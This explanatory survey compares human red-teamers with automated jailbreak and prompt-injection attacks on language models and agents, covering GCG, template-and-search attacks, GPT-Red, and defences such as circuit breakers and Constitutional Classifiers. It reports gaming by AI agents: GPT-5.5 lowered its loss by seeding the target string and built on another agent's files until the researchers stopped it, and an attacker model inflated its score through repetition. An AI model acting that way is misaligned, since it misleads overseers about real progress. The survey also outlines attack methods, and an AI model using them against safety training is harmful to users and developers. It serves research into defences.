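GCG searches by computing a loss, without anyone reading the target's replies. The red-teamers in Li and colleagues' study relied on their own judgement to write messages and didn't compute a loss. Many strong attacks combine loss-based search with human or model judgement, and the paper that introduced GCG includes a small example.

Zou and colleagues' ensemble of suffixes failed on about 52 of 388 requests to GPT-3.5. A researcher got nearly all of the failed requests through by rewording them, with 30 seconds for each and changes allowed only to the readable part of the prompt. Often a small change was enough, such as asking for a tutorial instead of instructions. If the researcher reworded those same 52 requests, the work took at most 26 minutes.

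Nobody tested the new wordings without the suffix, so some may have worked alone. That seems unlikely for most, because GPT-3.5 complied with only 1.8% of the original requests when asked directly. Probably the suffix had already brought the model close to complying, and a slightly milder wording was enough to make it comply.

Suffixes alone almost always failed on Claude 2. In one successful attack, Zou and colleagues first played a word game with the model, in which other words stood for the key terms of the request, and then sent the request with a suffix. The red-teamers who later broke RR used much the same method. Zou and colleagues conceded that this might look like a return to manual engineering, but thought a program could probably learn to do it.

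### A handwritten template and random search

Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024), in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, systematically combined search with human judgement. Their prompt consists of a handwritten set of rules for how the model must answer, the harmful request, and an adversarial suffix of 25 tokens. The rules prescribe the reply's opening words and layout and forbid the usual refusal phrases. They used the same template for every request to a given model.

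A random search then improves the suffix. At each step it changes a few neighbouring tokens at a random position and keeps the change if "Sure" becomes more probable as the first token of the reply. The search uses no gradients and runs for at most 10,000 steps, with up to ten restarts. For hard requests, it can start from a suffix that worked on an easier one, a technique Andriushchenko and colleagues call self-transfer.

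GCG has to target a longer phrase to keep the model on the request. Here the handwritten template does that by specifying what the model should write after its first word, so the search only has to elicit one token, which is far easier than eliciting a whole sentence.

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested the attack on the 50 AdvBench requests that Chao and colleagues had used for PAIR. They counted a reply as a success only if GPT-4 gave it a jailbreak score of 10 out of 10. Mazeika and colleagues trained the model R2D2 to resist GCG.

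| Target model | Template alone | Template and random search | Template, search and self-transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | – | – |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 28% | – | 96% |
| GPT-4o, standard template | 0% | – | – |
| GPT-4o, custom template | 72% | – | 100% |
| Gemma 7B | 20% | 84% | 100% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| R2D2, standard template | 8% | – | 12% |
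| R2D2, template with an example | 90% | 100% | – |

The paper reports a 100% success rate on nearly all the leading models of the time, but the method needed varied by model. The template alone was enough for GPT-3.5, but on Llama 3 8B it worked only when combined with random search. On GPT-4o, the standard template failed and adding random search barely helped, so the researchers wrote a new template.

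R2D2 is the clearest example of why a person had to examine the target model. Mazeika and colleagues had trained it to refuse prompts that consist of a request followed by a suffix, and the standard template worked on only 12% of requests, even with search and self-transfer. Andriushchenko and colleagues switched to a prompt containing an example of a harmful answer for the model to imitate, which worked on 90% of requests without search. The same prompt without search never worked on Llama 2, so it suited R2D2 but was not a better template in general.

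Claude's API doesn't reveal output probabilities, so Andriushchenko and colleagues did not search for suffixes on Claude itself. For most Claude models, they wrote the first words of the model's reply themselves, which the API allows. They also tried suffixes found on GPT-4. On Claude 3 Sonnet, the template alone succeeded on 2% of requests in one try, and adding a suffix found on GPT-4 raised this to 86%. On Claude 3 Opus and Claude 2.1, the added suffix never worked.

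The 100% figures are probably a little high. Three other judges scored the strongest attacks on ten of the models between 86% and 100%. On Claude 2.1, GPT-4 gave full marks to some replies that only copied the template's layout and left the steps blank. Andriushchenko and colleagues also warn that a perfect score doesn't always mean the reply would help an attacker.

### Reasoning guided by the target's loss

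The template attack starts with human judgement and then runs a search. *Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time* (Sabbaghi, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) alternates between judgement and search, and uses language models instead of humans for the judgement. Its attack resembles PAIR, but PAIR's attacker model has only the target's replies and a judge's scores, and a flat refusal looks the same whether the prompt nearly worked or was hopeless. The newer attack uses the target's loss on an agreeable opening phrase, which can distinguish these cases.

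The attack refines a set of instructions for the attacker model. One round goes like this:

1. The attacker model writes 16 prompts from the current instructions.
2. The target model's output probabilities give the loss for each prompt, and the program sorts the prompts from best to worst.
3. A second model reads the sorted prompts and explains what the better ones have in common. It does this eight times.
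4. A third model turns each explanation into a new version of the instructions.
5. The program scores each version by the lowest loss among the prompts it produces. It keeps the best 32 versions seen so far and continues from the best of these.

The second model never receives the losses themselves. In early trials, the weaker models Sabbaghi and colleagues used couldn't sort prompts by loss, so the program sorts them and the second model interprets them. After 15 rounds, the attack has sent the target 240 prompts to answer and computed the loss about 1,900 additional times.

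Sabbaghi and colleagues compared the new method with other attacks on 50 HarmBench requests and checked the successes by hand. They used Mixtral as the attacker model for the new method, PAIR and TAP.

| Target model | GCG | Template and random search | PAIR | TAP | Adversarial reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32% | 48% | 34% | 48% | 60% |
| Llama 3 8B | 44% | 100% | 66% | 76% | 88% |
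| Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers (RR) | 2% | 0% | 22% | 32% | 44% |
| Mistral 7B with circuit breakers | 6% | 0% | 32% | 40% | 70% |
| R2D2 | 0% | 12% | 98% | 100% | 100% |

The handwritten template's success rate fell from 100% on Llama 3 8B to 0% once circuit breakers were added. Nobody had adapted the template to that defence, so the result doesn't show what its inventors might have achieved against it. The reasoning attack reached 44% on the defended model with single messages, not far below the 51.7% that Li and colleagues' red-teamers reached in conversation on a larger set of HarmBench requests. However, the red-teamers couldn't see any probabilities.

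Successful prompts against RR usually didn't produce the opening phrase that the loss rewards. Sometimes the model refused first and then complied. The loss stayed high throughout, but it was lower on average for attempts that eventually worked. So the loss can help identify the more promising of two prompts even when it is a poor measure of success.

The loss helped a weak attacker model more than a strong one. Against Llama 3 8B, replacing Mixtral with the weaker Vicuna cut PAIR's success rate from 66% to 20% and TAP's from 76% to 18%, but the reasoning attack's only from 88% to 64%. More search guided by better feedback can evidently make up for some lack of skill in writing prompts. PAIR, which lacks that feedback, found only two more jailbreaks against Llama 2 when Sabbaghi and colleagues gave it 15 rounds instead of the usual three. Their own method found 37% of its jailbreaks after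 the third round.

They also tried to test the feedback directly. They took ten requests on which the attack had succeeded against RR after more than one round, and reran it with the prompts in the wrong order when the second model read them. Four of the ten attacks succeeded with the order shuffled, and five with it reversed. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the attack had already succeeded on all ten requests and the attacker model samples its prompts at random, so an ordinary rerun might also have lost some. The program also still used the true losses to choose which instructions to develop, so the test concerns only the explanations, and about half of the attacks worked with misleading ones.

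For closed models, the attack needs a stand-in model whose probabilities it can read. Sending GPT-4o only the best prompt found on Llama 2 worked for 34% of requests, while sending every prompt collected during the search worked for 94%. Llama 2's probabilities helped find the kind of prompt that might work on GPT-4o but were poor at predicting which one would, and trying them all made up for that. Averaging the losses of three open models worked for 56% of requests on o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, compared with 16% for PAIR. The best result on Cygnet was 2%, although people had broken an earlier test version on most requests.

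This attack changes the instructions but not the attacker model. *Red-TTT* (2026) describes a method that also updates a small set of added weights in the attacker model between rounds of an attack on a single request. The target's responses to earlier attempts thus train the model that writes later ones.

### Agents that write the optimizer

People wrote the search procedures in all of the attacks above, but in *Claudini* (2026), AI agents wrote them. The main agent, Claude Opus 4.6, started with code and results for 33 earlier attack methods, most of them relatives of GCG. It repeatedly wrote a new optimizer, ran it with a fixed amount of computation and checked the resulting loss, but it never wrote an attack string itself.

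The researchers wanted to measure the optimizers without any help from the meaning of the text, so the task was to find a 15-token input that made a model output ten random tokens. This task involves no topic to disguise or refusal to overcome. The agent ran 100 experiments, working in turn on Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B.

The researchers compared the agent with Optuna, a program that tunes numerical settings automatically. Optuna tried 100 settings for each of 25 earlier methods, and its best loss on Qwen was 1.41. The agent had beaten that by its sixth experiment, and its 82nd version reached 0.12.

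The advantage shrinks on random strings that neither the agent nor Optuna had used in development. I-GCG, an improved version of GCG, was the best of the earlier methods after tuning.

| Optimizer | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 2 7B | Gemma 7B | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3 8B | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 7.62 | 4.15 | 5.04 | 1.78 | 3.55 | 4.43 |
| GCG, tuned | 5.32 | 3.05 | 3.55 | 1.68 | 2.72 | 3.26 |
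| I-GCG, tuned | 2.24 | 3.16 | 3.27 | 1.86 | 2.01 | 2.51 |
| Agent's version 82 | 0.27 | 4.49 | 2.33 | 1.41 | 0.77 | 1.85 |

The agent's optimizer did worse than plain GCG on Llama 2, even though that was one of the models the agent had worked on. The tenfold lead comes largely from the results on Qwen.

The more practical test used Meta-SecAlign, a pair of models that Meta trained to resist prompt injection. Each of 50 harmless tasks came with untrusted text containing a suffix optimized to make the model answer with the single word "Hacked". On the 70-billion-parameter version, Claude's best method succeeded every time, compared with 82% for the best tuned earlier method. On the 8-billion-parameter version, Claude's best method reached 84%, and one by another agent, Kimi K2.6, reached 92%. None of the agents had developed its optimizer on these models or on prompt injection. The results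 show that better search can defeat this defence when the attacker has the weights. They are weaker evidence about jailbreaks, since a one-word answer is a much simpler goal than a full set of harmful instructions.

The agents relied heavily on earlier human work. Claude's best loss on Qwen was 0.12 with the full library of methods and 2.12 when it started with only GCG, even though it used its internet access to find one of the missing methods. With only GCG, GPT-5.5 mostly adjusted that method's settings, and its loss rose from 1.06 to 6.03. It also found the files of a Claude agent running on the same machines and tried to build on them, until the researchers stopped the run.

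Most of the progress came from combining known methods. Claude's sixth version combined the method of Hu and colleagues, which gradually narrows mixtures of tokens, with I-GCG's way of rescaling gradients. A later version also changed how the loss adds up over tokens, and 46 variants that differed only in their settings led from there to version 82. The few new ideas were mainly ways to escape when the search got stuck, such as randomly replacing tokens after a long time without improvement. They came after the record, and the best version that used them reached only 0.37.

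People also had to decide what counted as progress. GPT-5.5 found within eight attempts that it could start the search with a copy of the target string in the input, because the input was longer than the target. This gave a very low loss without improving the optimizer. The researchers told the agent to stop and left the result out of their main comparison.

### Dividing the credit

It is tempting to read the contribution of each part from tables like the one for the template attack. Llama 3 8B goes from 0% to 100% when the search begins, so the search seems to deserve all the credit. But that only shows what search adds once the template is there. A fair division needs four results: neither part, the template alone, the search alone, and both together. The part of the success that belongs to the combination is then

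both − template alone − search alone + neither.

For GPT-4o, the custom template scored 72% and the full attack 100%. Suppose that asking directly scores 0%. The 28-point gain would then come from combining the template with search if search alone also scored 0%, but from search itself if search alone scored 28%. Andriushchenko and colleagues didn't test search alone on any model, so their results can't show whether the combination adds anything beyond the separate effects of the template and search.

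Two results give a rough idea of how much the template contributes. GCG works without a template, and Chao and colleagues measured a 54% success rate for it on Llama 2 with the same 50 requests, about the same as random search with the template but without self-transfer. Attacks can therefore often succeed on that model without a template, at least when they use gradients. For the random-token task, *Claudini* removed the template from Andriushchenko and colleagues' method, and the remaining search ranked 27th of the 33 earlier methods, with an average loss of 12.33. This exaggerates the weakness of the search, because ten arbitrary tokens are much harder to force than one "Sure", but it still suggests that such a simple search depends heavily on the template to succeed.

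Search and judgement can also overlap within each part of an attack. Andriushchenko and colleagues improved the rules of their template one at a time by measuring success on GPT-3.5, and they refined the template for GPT-4o by hand while watching its output probabilities. Both processes are slow forms of search. Apparently blind search may also rely on human reasoning. The same researchers won a competition to find secret trigger strings that the organizers had planted in five versions of Llama 2. There are about 3 × 10²² possible five-token triggers. The researchers reasoned that training on a trigger would have moved the embeddings of its tokens unusually far, and they compared the five models to find such tokens. For four of the models, this left between 33 and 62 candidate tokens, which can form at most about 900 million five-token triggers. Random search could then find strings that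 worked nearly as well as the real ones. It is hard to say how much of that success to credit to the search, which would have been hopeless without the shortlist but was still needed to find the strings.

A more useful experiment keeps the amount of testing fixed and varies how much the designer may redesign. *AutoRISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026) did this with a coding agent that edits a program for generating jailbreak prompts. The agent gets 30 five-minute cycles against GPT-4.1. After each cycle, it checks which attacks worked, forms a hypothesis about why, edits the program and keeps the edit if the score improves. All three versions of the experiment started from the same nine techniques.

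| What the agent could change | Average success, cycles 18–30 | Best cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical settings only | 46% | 55% |
| Settings and new prompt templates | 64% | 83% |
| Any part of the program | 79% | 85% |

These are shares of individual attempts, not of requests. With numbers alone, the agent soon settled on the few starting techniques that worked and could not improve further. With full freedom, it wrote programs that combined several techniques in one prompt and chose the disguise based on the type of request. As in Claudini, much of the gain came from combining methods people had already invented.

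The 33-point difference between the first and last rows is good evidence that design matters when the number of cycles stays the same. The difference between templates and full freedom is less certain. It averages 15 points but is only two points in the best cycle. Gautam and colleagues also report just one series of 30 cycles for each version, on one target model, and the judges that scored the final results had also guided the agent's edits. In all three versions, the agent read detailed scores after every cycle, so the experiment measures what better design adds to a given amount of testing. It doesn't show how well the same agent would have done if it had written its attacks without seeing any results.

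## Humans and automated attackers against the same defences

The 2024 red-teaming study compared experienced people with automated attacks that had not been adapted to the defences. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues instead chose and tuned an automated attack for each of twelve published defences. They also ran a public competition in which people attacked some of the same systems. They tested ten of the defences against prompt injection and two, RPO and circuit breakers, against jailbreaks.

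Most of the prompt-injection tests used AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks for AI agents. While reading a calendar entry for its user, an agent might find a planted instruction to email a stranger. The AgentDojo figures below are for agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, except where the defence is itself a model.

| Defence | How it works | Attack | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks off trusted text with special delimiters | Evolutionary search | 99% |
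| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Evolutionary search | 95% |
| RPO | Adds a protective prompt found by gradient search | Reinforcement learning | 98% |
| Circuit breakers | Retrain the model's internal activity on harmful text | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on examples of prompt injection | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model on examples of prompt injection | Evolutionary search | 96% |
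| Protect AI | Classifier that screens text | Evolutionary search | 90% |
| Prompt-Guard | Classifier that screens text | Evolutionary search | 94% |
| Model Armor | Classifier that screens text | Evolutionary search | 90% |
| PIGuard | Classifier that screens text | Evolutionary search | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether a text stops a model from repeating a secret key | Reinforcement learning | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
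| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares its actions | Evolutionary search | 89% |

Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Their tests usually used fixed lists of old attacks, or general methods such as GCG that nobody had adapted to the defence. The Meta-SecAlign paper, for example, reported a 2% success rate for AgentDojo's fixed attacks.

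The model behind a defence also mattered. With GPT-5 Mini as the agent, the search succeeded 75% of the time without an added defence and between 47% and 81% of the time with one. The results also can't be used to rank the attacks, because Nasr and colleagues tested each defence with the attack they expected to work best against it.

### How the automated attackers worked

The reinforcement-learning attacker is a language model without safety training. Nasr and colleagues gave it the section of each defence's paper that explains the method, then let it practise on the defended system:

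1. The attacker model sends a string and sees the reply.
2. A scoring function written for that defence rates the result. For the two jailbreak defences, the score combined the probability of the forbidden text with the HarmBench judge's rating.
3. The attacker model thinks about the reply and the score, then writes a new string. A session lasts five rounds, and its best string sets its score.
4. After 32 sessions on the same task, training adjusts the attacker model's weights to make the approaches that scored above average more likely.

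The attacker therefore learns within a session by reading replies, much as PAIR does, and between sessions through changes to its weights. One pass through these steps uses 160 strings, far fewer than GCG tries, though each string requires a language model to reason and write.

Against Data Sentinel, the early strings were simple and failed every time. Midway through training a few partly worked, and the attacker quickly refined them into one that exploited specific details of the defence. Against StruQ it also learned to cheat in a way that revealed nothing about the defence. The goal was to make the target output a certain word, and repeating that word many times raised the attacker's score because language models tend to continue repetitions.

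The evolutionary search keeps a pool of attack strings and does not change the weights. In each round, it picks some earlier strings and gives them to Gemini 2.5 Pro with their scores and the target's responses. Gemini generates eight new versions. The program tries them on the target, and another language model rates each result from 1 to 10, a finer scale that lets the search identify attacks that nearly succeed.

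A search like this can fill its pool with copies of one idea. To prevent that, the program keeps several separate pools and groups the strings in each by length and by how much they differ from the others. A new string competes only with similar ones, so an unusual idea can survive even when a more common one scores higher.

The search found no strategy that the researchers recognized as new. Many successful strings presented the harmful action as a routine step the agent had to complete before helping the user. Against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded 76% of the time without details of how the defence worked. When given those details, it soon found instructions that took effect only during the agent's normal run, and its success rate rose to 95%.

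Nasr and colleagues ran a gradient attack, standard GCG, against only one defence, RPO. It succeeded on 96% of HarmBench requests, compared with 98% for their reinforcement learning attack. They nevertheless recommend attacks that operate directly on text, because gradient search works poorly on discrete tokens. They also describe existing automated attacks as slow, compute-intensive and dependent on careful tuning.

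These reasons are sensible, but the test on RPO does little to support them. The difference of two percentage points is negligible, and RPO was a weak defence. The same kinds of attack worked with and without its protective prompt, so both methods may have been strong enough to break the underlying model. Results on circuit breakers would be more informative, since ordinary GCG had almost always failed against them, but Nasr and colleagues attacked that defence only with reinforcement learning.

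### People against search on 29 scenarios

The human competition had more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Each challenge paired a task for the user with a harmful action for the attacker. Participants typed text into a web page, watched the agent's reasoning and actions, and tried again. They didn't know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence.

People and the evolutionary search attacked the same systems in 29 scenarios, each a combination of task, defence and model. The results depend on how human attempts are counted.

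| Attacker | Scenarios broken |
|---|---|
| All participants together | 100% |
| Best participant who tried all 29 | 75% |
| Evolutionary search, up to 800 queries | 69% |
| The other two participants who tried all 29 | Below 69% |

The 100% is an ensemble ASR, and up to several hundred people tried each scenario. If 100 people each had an independent 5% chance of breaking a scenario, at least one would succeed 99.4% of the time. The result shows that every system had a weakness a person could find, but it is a poor measure of any one person's ability.

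The search had only one run per scenario. Nasr and colleagues found that its results varied greatly from run to run and expect repeated runs to improve them considerably. If every scenario had the same 69% chance of being broken in each run, three independent runs would break 97% of them. The real gain would be smaller, because some scenarios are harder than others. Most runs stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, so dividing the same 800 queries among several fresh starts might have achieved more.

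Comparing the search with individuals avoids the problem of group size, but the comparison includes only three people. The search broke 20 of the 29 scenarios (69%) and the best person broke about 22 (75%), a lead of roughly two scenarios. The participants also divided their time unevenly among the scenarios, while the search had the same limit on each. An equal budget could have shifted the result in either direction.

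The prizes and scoring encouraged people to keep submitting shorter attacks after they had broken a scenario, whereas the search never had to shorten its attacks. First place paid $8,000, and the shortest successful text in each challenge earned $200. Each success scored 5,000 points minus the number of tokens used.

This may help explain some unexpected success rates per submission. In one challenge, 9.3% of submissions worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash without a defence and 23.8% worked with Prompt-Guard in front of it. A filter that blocks text is very unlikely to have made the model so much easier to attack. The gap more likely comes from differences in who took part and how often they resubmitted a working attack.

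Participants reportedly beat every challenge, yet the published success rate for GPT-5 on one travel task is 0.0%, with and without a defence. The successes may have been too rare to show after rounding, or they may have failed the competition's stricter test, which required the agent to finish the user's task as well as the attacker's. The comparison with the search counted only the attacker's task.

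The 29 scenarios are good evidence that a large group of motivated people finds weaknesses that one automated run misses. They don't show that a skilled person beats a good automated attacker given the same number of attempts.

### A trained attacker overtakes people

In a newer comparison, automated attacks did far better than human ones. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo, Nasr and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker model that OpenAI trained with about as much computation as some of its largest reinforcement-learning runs.

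GPT-Red learned through self-play, in which an attacker and several defending models train at the same time. In each exercise, GPT-Red controls one piece of what a defender reads, such as a search result, and has a goal, such as getting the defender to send private data to an outside address. It can test drafts on the defender before submitting a final version. It earns a reward if the final attack works and follows the rules, while the defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing its original task. As the defenders improve, old attacks stop working and GPT-Red has to find new ones.

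The testing tool gives GPT-Red the defender's full response, ratings from other models and often the probabilities of the defender's tokens to reason about. GPT-Red can also write programs that fill in templates or combine several strategies, so it can generate more attacks when that seems useful.

Wallace and colleagues measured the value of this feedback with a model they had not trained to attack. The model either made independent attempts or read the result of each query before writing the next. Reading the results led to more successes, and the advantage grew with the number of queries. This is unusually direct evidence that targeted intelligence helps, because both conditions used the same model and the same number of queries.

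The comparison with people uses scenarios from a public competition that the company Gray Swan ran in late 2025, with sponsors including the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Dziemian, Lin and colleagues report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, in 41 scenarios involving office tools, programming and computer use. In most scenarios, an attack had to trigger a harmful action and keep any sign of it out of the agent's final reply. Between 0.5% and 8.5% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model.

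OpenAI rebuilt the scenarios internally and had GPT-Red attack GPT-5.1. According to the company's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and people in 13%. None of the scenarios came from GPT-Red's training.

The gap is too large to be chance, but its meaning depends on what the 13% measures. If it is the share of scenarios that any participant broke, GPT-Red outperformed all the participants combined. If it is the share of human attacks that worked, GPT-Red outperformed the typical human attack, and the best participants may have done much better than average. Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-5.5, an ordinary model without this training, roughly matched people when it wrote a single attack, which fits the second reading better. The original competition's results also fit that reading, since 8,648 of the 67,634 attacks submitted for judging succeeded,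 or 12.8%. However, that figure covers all 13 models, so the match could be a coincidence.

The distinction matters because skill varied widely among the participants. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results. An average over all human attacks would understate what those people could do, while the 100% in the earlier competition leaves out how often everyone else failed.

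Even on the less impressive reading, GPT-Red is a much stronger attacker than the evolutionary search from 2025. It also succeeded outside the competition, against a live AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, got the agent to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancelled another customer's order.

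### What the 2026 system cards add

Several system cards (developers' reports on how a new model was tested) from 2026 include attacks by people or automated attackers, but developers rarely use both on the same tasks.

The card for Claude Opus 4.8 comes close to comparing human and automated attackers against the same defences. VentureBeat reports that Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan, succeeded in 7.03% of single attempts when the model was working as a programming agent, and in 2.09% with additional safeguards. Professional red-teamers attacked the model in 129 web environments, where it was much more vulnerable. But a web browser exposes an agent to different material from a programming task, so the difference can't be attributed to the human attackers.

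OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), the model failed on about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks, which arrive in the user's own messages. It failed more often when attacks came through tools and outside content. The low figure is evidence that the training worked against GPT-Red, but, as with the model trained to resist GCG, it is a poor guide to how well the model would resist a new attacker.

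The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) charts results from both Shade and the human competition, which Gray Swan has repeated several times since 2025. Both sets of results are useful for comparing models, but to compare the attackers, a developer would have to give people and Shade the same tasks and the same number of attempts.

### People who write scripts

Automation also came out ahead in an earlier and quite different study. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) analysed 400 days of activity on Crucible, a website where people practise attacking AI systems, covering 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges. The researchers work for Dreadnode, the company that runs the site.

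Most of the challenges involve a hidden piece of text called a flag. In some, the flag is in the model's instructions, which tell it to keep the text secret. In others, users must access a protected database, run forbidden commands or make the model write an exact phrase. The targets were mostly GPT-3.5, Mixtral and Llama models. These tasks test whether a model follows its developer's instructions, and few involve the kind of harmful content that safety training covers.

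Mulla and colleagues count each user's work on one challenge as a case. Users who automated at least part of their work solved 69.5% of their cases, and users who worked entirely by hand solved 47.6%.

| Approach | Cases | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Automated only | 160 | 76.9% |
| Automated and manual | 187 | 63.1% |
| Manual only | About 6,300 | 47.6% |

Mulla and colleagues didn't ask users whether they automated their attacks, so they had to infer it. They split each user's activity into sessions and first applied simple rules. A session with more than 1,000 requests, or more than 40 within a minute, counted as automated, and one with ten or fewer requests counted as manual. For less obvious sessions they used a trained classifier, then two language models to assess the content. A session counted as automated if either language model labelled it that way. The researchers acknowledge that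 this probably mislabelled some manual sessions.

The rules that label sessions as manual or automated also separate them by persistence. A visitor who tried three prompts and left was counted as manual, while anyone who sent thousands of requests was counted as automated. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts, compared with 8 for manual sessions. The median user made 18 attempts in total, and 41.1% of users never solved anything. The lower success rate for manual sessions therefore includes many people who made few attempts.

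Users also chose whether to automate, and only about 5% did. Those who did probably had more programming experience and determination than the average visitor, which would help with any method. The difficulty of the challenges also affects the comparison, because users have little reason to write a script for a problem they can solve by hand in two minutes. Difficulty alone doesn't explain automation's lead, since automated cases had the higher success rate on 25 of the 30 challenges. But many of those comparisons include only a handful of automated cases, and the challenge called "fragile" had a single automated success.

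The cases that mixed manual and automated work are hard to interpret for a similar reason. They did worse than the purely automated ones, but working by hand may not be the cause. Some users may have turned to a script only after their own ideas had failed, which would leave the mixed group with the harder problems.

In the automated attacks, a person decided what each script should vary and often studied the results before running it again. In one session, a script made 614 attempts to extract a flag from a protected database. It varied the database commands, the comments inside them and the surrounding explanation until a version with a slightly misspelled table name worked. Automation made it practical to try so many versions. In another case, a person working by hand got a flag on the twelfth attempt by phrasing the request as a riddle.

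None of these users had access to gradients, because Crucible shows only the target's replies. The study is therefore evidence that people do better when they can test many ideas, though self-selection makes it impossible to say how much better.

### From prompt injection to jailbreaks

The comparisons on the 29 scenarios and with GPT-Red both concern prompt injection, and there are reasons to doubt that their results apply to jailbreaks. An injection usually asks for a single action that might be normal in another context, such as sending an email, and the attacker has to make it look like part of the model's task. A jailbreak has to overcome training against the content itself, and the answer must then be detailed enough to count as a success.

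Scoring is also easier for injections, because a program can usually check whether the agent took the harmful action. Automated attackers work best with reliable scores, and the judges that score jailbreaks are much less reliable. In both competitions, attackers could plant only one piece of text and couldn't hold a conversation, which was the method that had worked so well for the 2024 red-teamers. These three differences suggest people might do relatively better on jailbreaks than these results imply.

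However, reinforcement learning achieved a 100% success rate against circuit breakers, the defence on which Li and colleagues' red-teamers had reached 51.7%. The conditions were very different, because the automated attacker could read about the defence, see probabilities and practise repeatedly. Still, the result makes it likely that automated attackers can break jailbreak defences. Nasr and colleagues didn't test people on either of their two jailbreak defences, so their study offers no direct comparison.

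Recent automated tests don't fill this gap. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) ran four families of automated jailbreaks on the two Claude models, using 7,826 harmful requests and a panel of three judges. Both models resisted most attacks. Nearly all fixed disguises failed, and most of the successes came from attacks that adapted over repeated attempts. This suggests that feedback helps attackers more than fixed disguises do, but the study compared automated attacks only with one another.

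The largest tests of human attackers against a jailbreak defence involve Constitutional Classifiers, which Sharma, Tong and colleagues developed at Anthropic and described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). One classifier screens the user's input, and another checks the reply as the model writes it and can stop it partway. The researchers wrote rules describing permitted and forbidden content, had language models generate examples from those rules, and trained the classifiers on the examples.

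The aim was to stop universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that work on nearly every dangerous question in a field. These worry developers more than isolated successes do, because a dangerous project would need answers to many questions. They are also much harder to achieve than success on a single request, which is what most other studies measure.

In a first trial, 183 active participants attacked an early version for two months, with up to $15,000 on offer. Sharma and colleagues estimate that they spent 4,720 hours in total (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). Nobody got answers to all ten forbidden questions with even half the detail an unrestricted model would give, and nobody got more than six answers with detail similar to that model's. But the early version refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

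Anthropic then opened an improved version to the public for a week in February 2025. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it and held more than 300,000 chats. They had to get it to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody succeeded in the first five days, but four entrants then did, one of them with what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak. Another strategy was borderline because it needed changes for some questions and parts of the answer for the last one. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

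The successful approaches included encodings, role-play and replacing harmful words with innocent ones, much like the code words that had worked against circuit breakers. Attacks were easier in this test than they would be in practice. Attackers could see from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could have investigated suspicious accounts and updated the system.

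This human attack was also high-volume. Its 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats, an average of almost 900 each, and produced one universal jailbreak. Anthropic's automated test had used 10,000 prepared jailbreak prompts, of which 86% worked without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. Those prompts couldn't adapt to the system's responses, so the test doesn't show how a determined automated attacker would have compared with the participants. In 2026, UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported that a fully automated attack had since succeeded against a version of this system, using hundreds of thousands of queries.

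## What each attack costs and what more attempts buy

GCG's 256,000 strings and PAIR's few dozen prompts aren't directly comparable because they involve different work. Each GCG string of about 100 tokens only requires the target model to compute the probability of the opening phrase. With PAIR, the target writes a full answer to every prompt, and the attacker model and the judge also have to run.

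Calls to the target model are easy to count, and they matter when attacking a commercial chatbot because the provider can see and limit them, but they leave out work the attacker does on other machines. Total computation includes every model involved, but outsiders can only guess how much a closed model uses. Money better reflects what limits an attacker, though prices change quickly. Hours of work are the obvious measure for human red-teamers, but converting them into the other units requires assuming a wage.

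### A worked comparison

Processing text takes a language model roughly

operations = 2 × parameters × tokens,

because each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, use this approximation to put different attacks on one scale.

For a target model with 7 billion parameters, processing one 100-token GCG string takes 1.4 × 10¹² operations, so processing 256,000 of them takes about 3.6 × 10¹⁷. The 500 gradient computations add less than 1%. A PAIR-style attack might run for 20 rounds, with one call each to an attacker model, the target and a judge per round. If every call handles 1,000 tokens and all three models have 7 billion parameters, the attack takes 8.4 × 10¹⁴ operations, about 1/400 as many as GCG. GCG sends the target 12,800 times as many strings, so comparing the attacks by string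 count would overstate the difference in computation.

A larger attacker model narrows the gap further:

| Attacker model | Cost of 20 rounds | GCG's cost relative to this |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 8.4 × 10¹⁴ | About 430 times |
| 70 billion | 3.4 × 10¹⁵ | About 110 times |
| 700 billion | 2.9 × 10¹⁶ | About 13 times |

GCG costs less than three times as much as PAIR when PAIR uses the largest attacker model and its full 90 prompts. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends*, by Panfilov and colleagues, found that stronger attacker models succeed more often, so an attacker may well accept the extra expense of a larger model.

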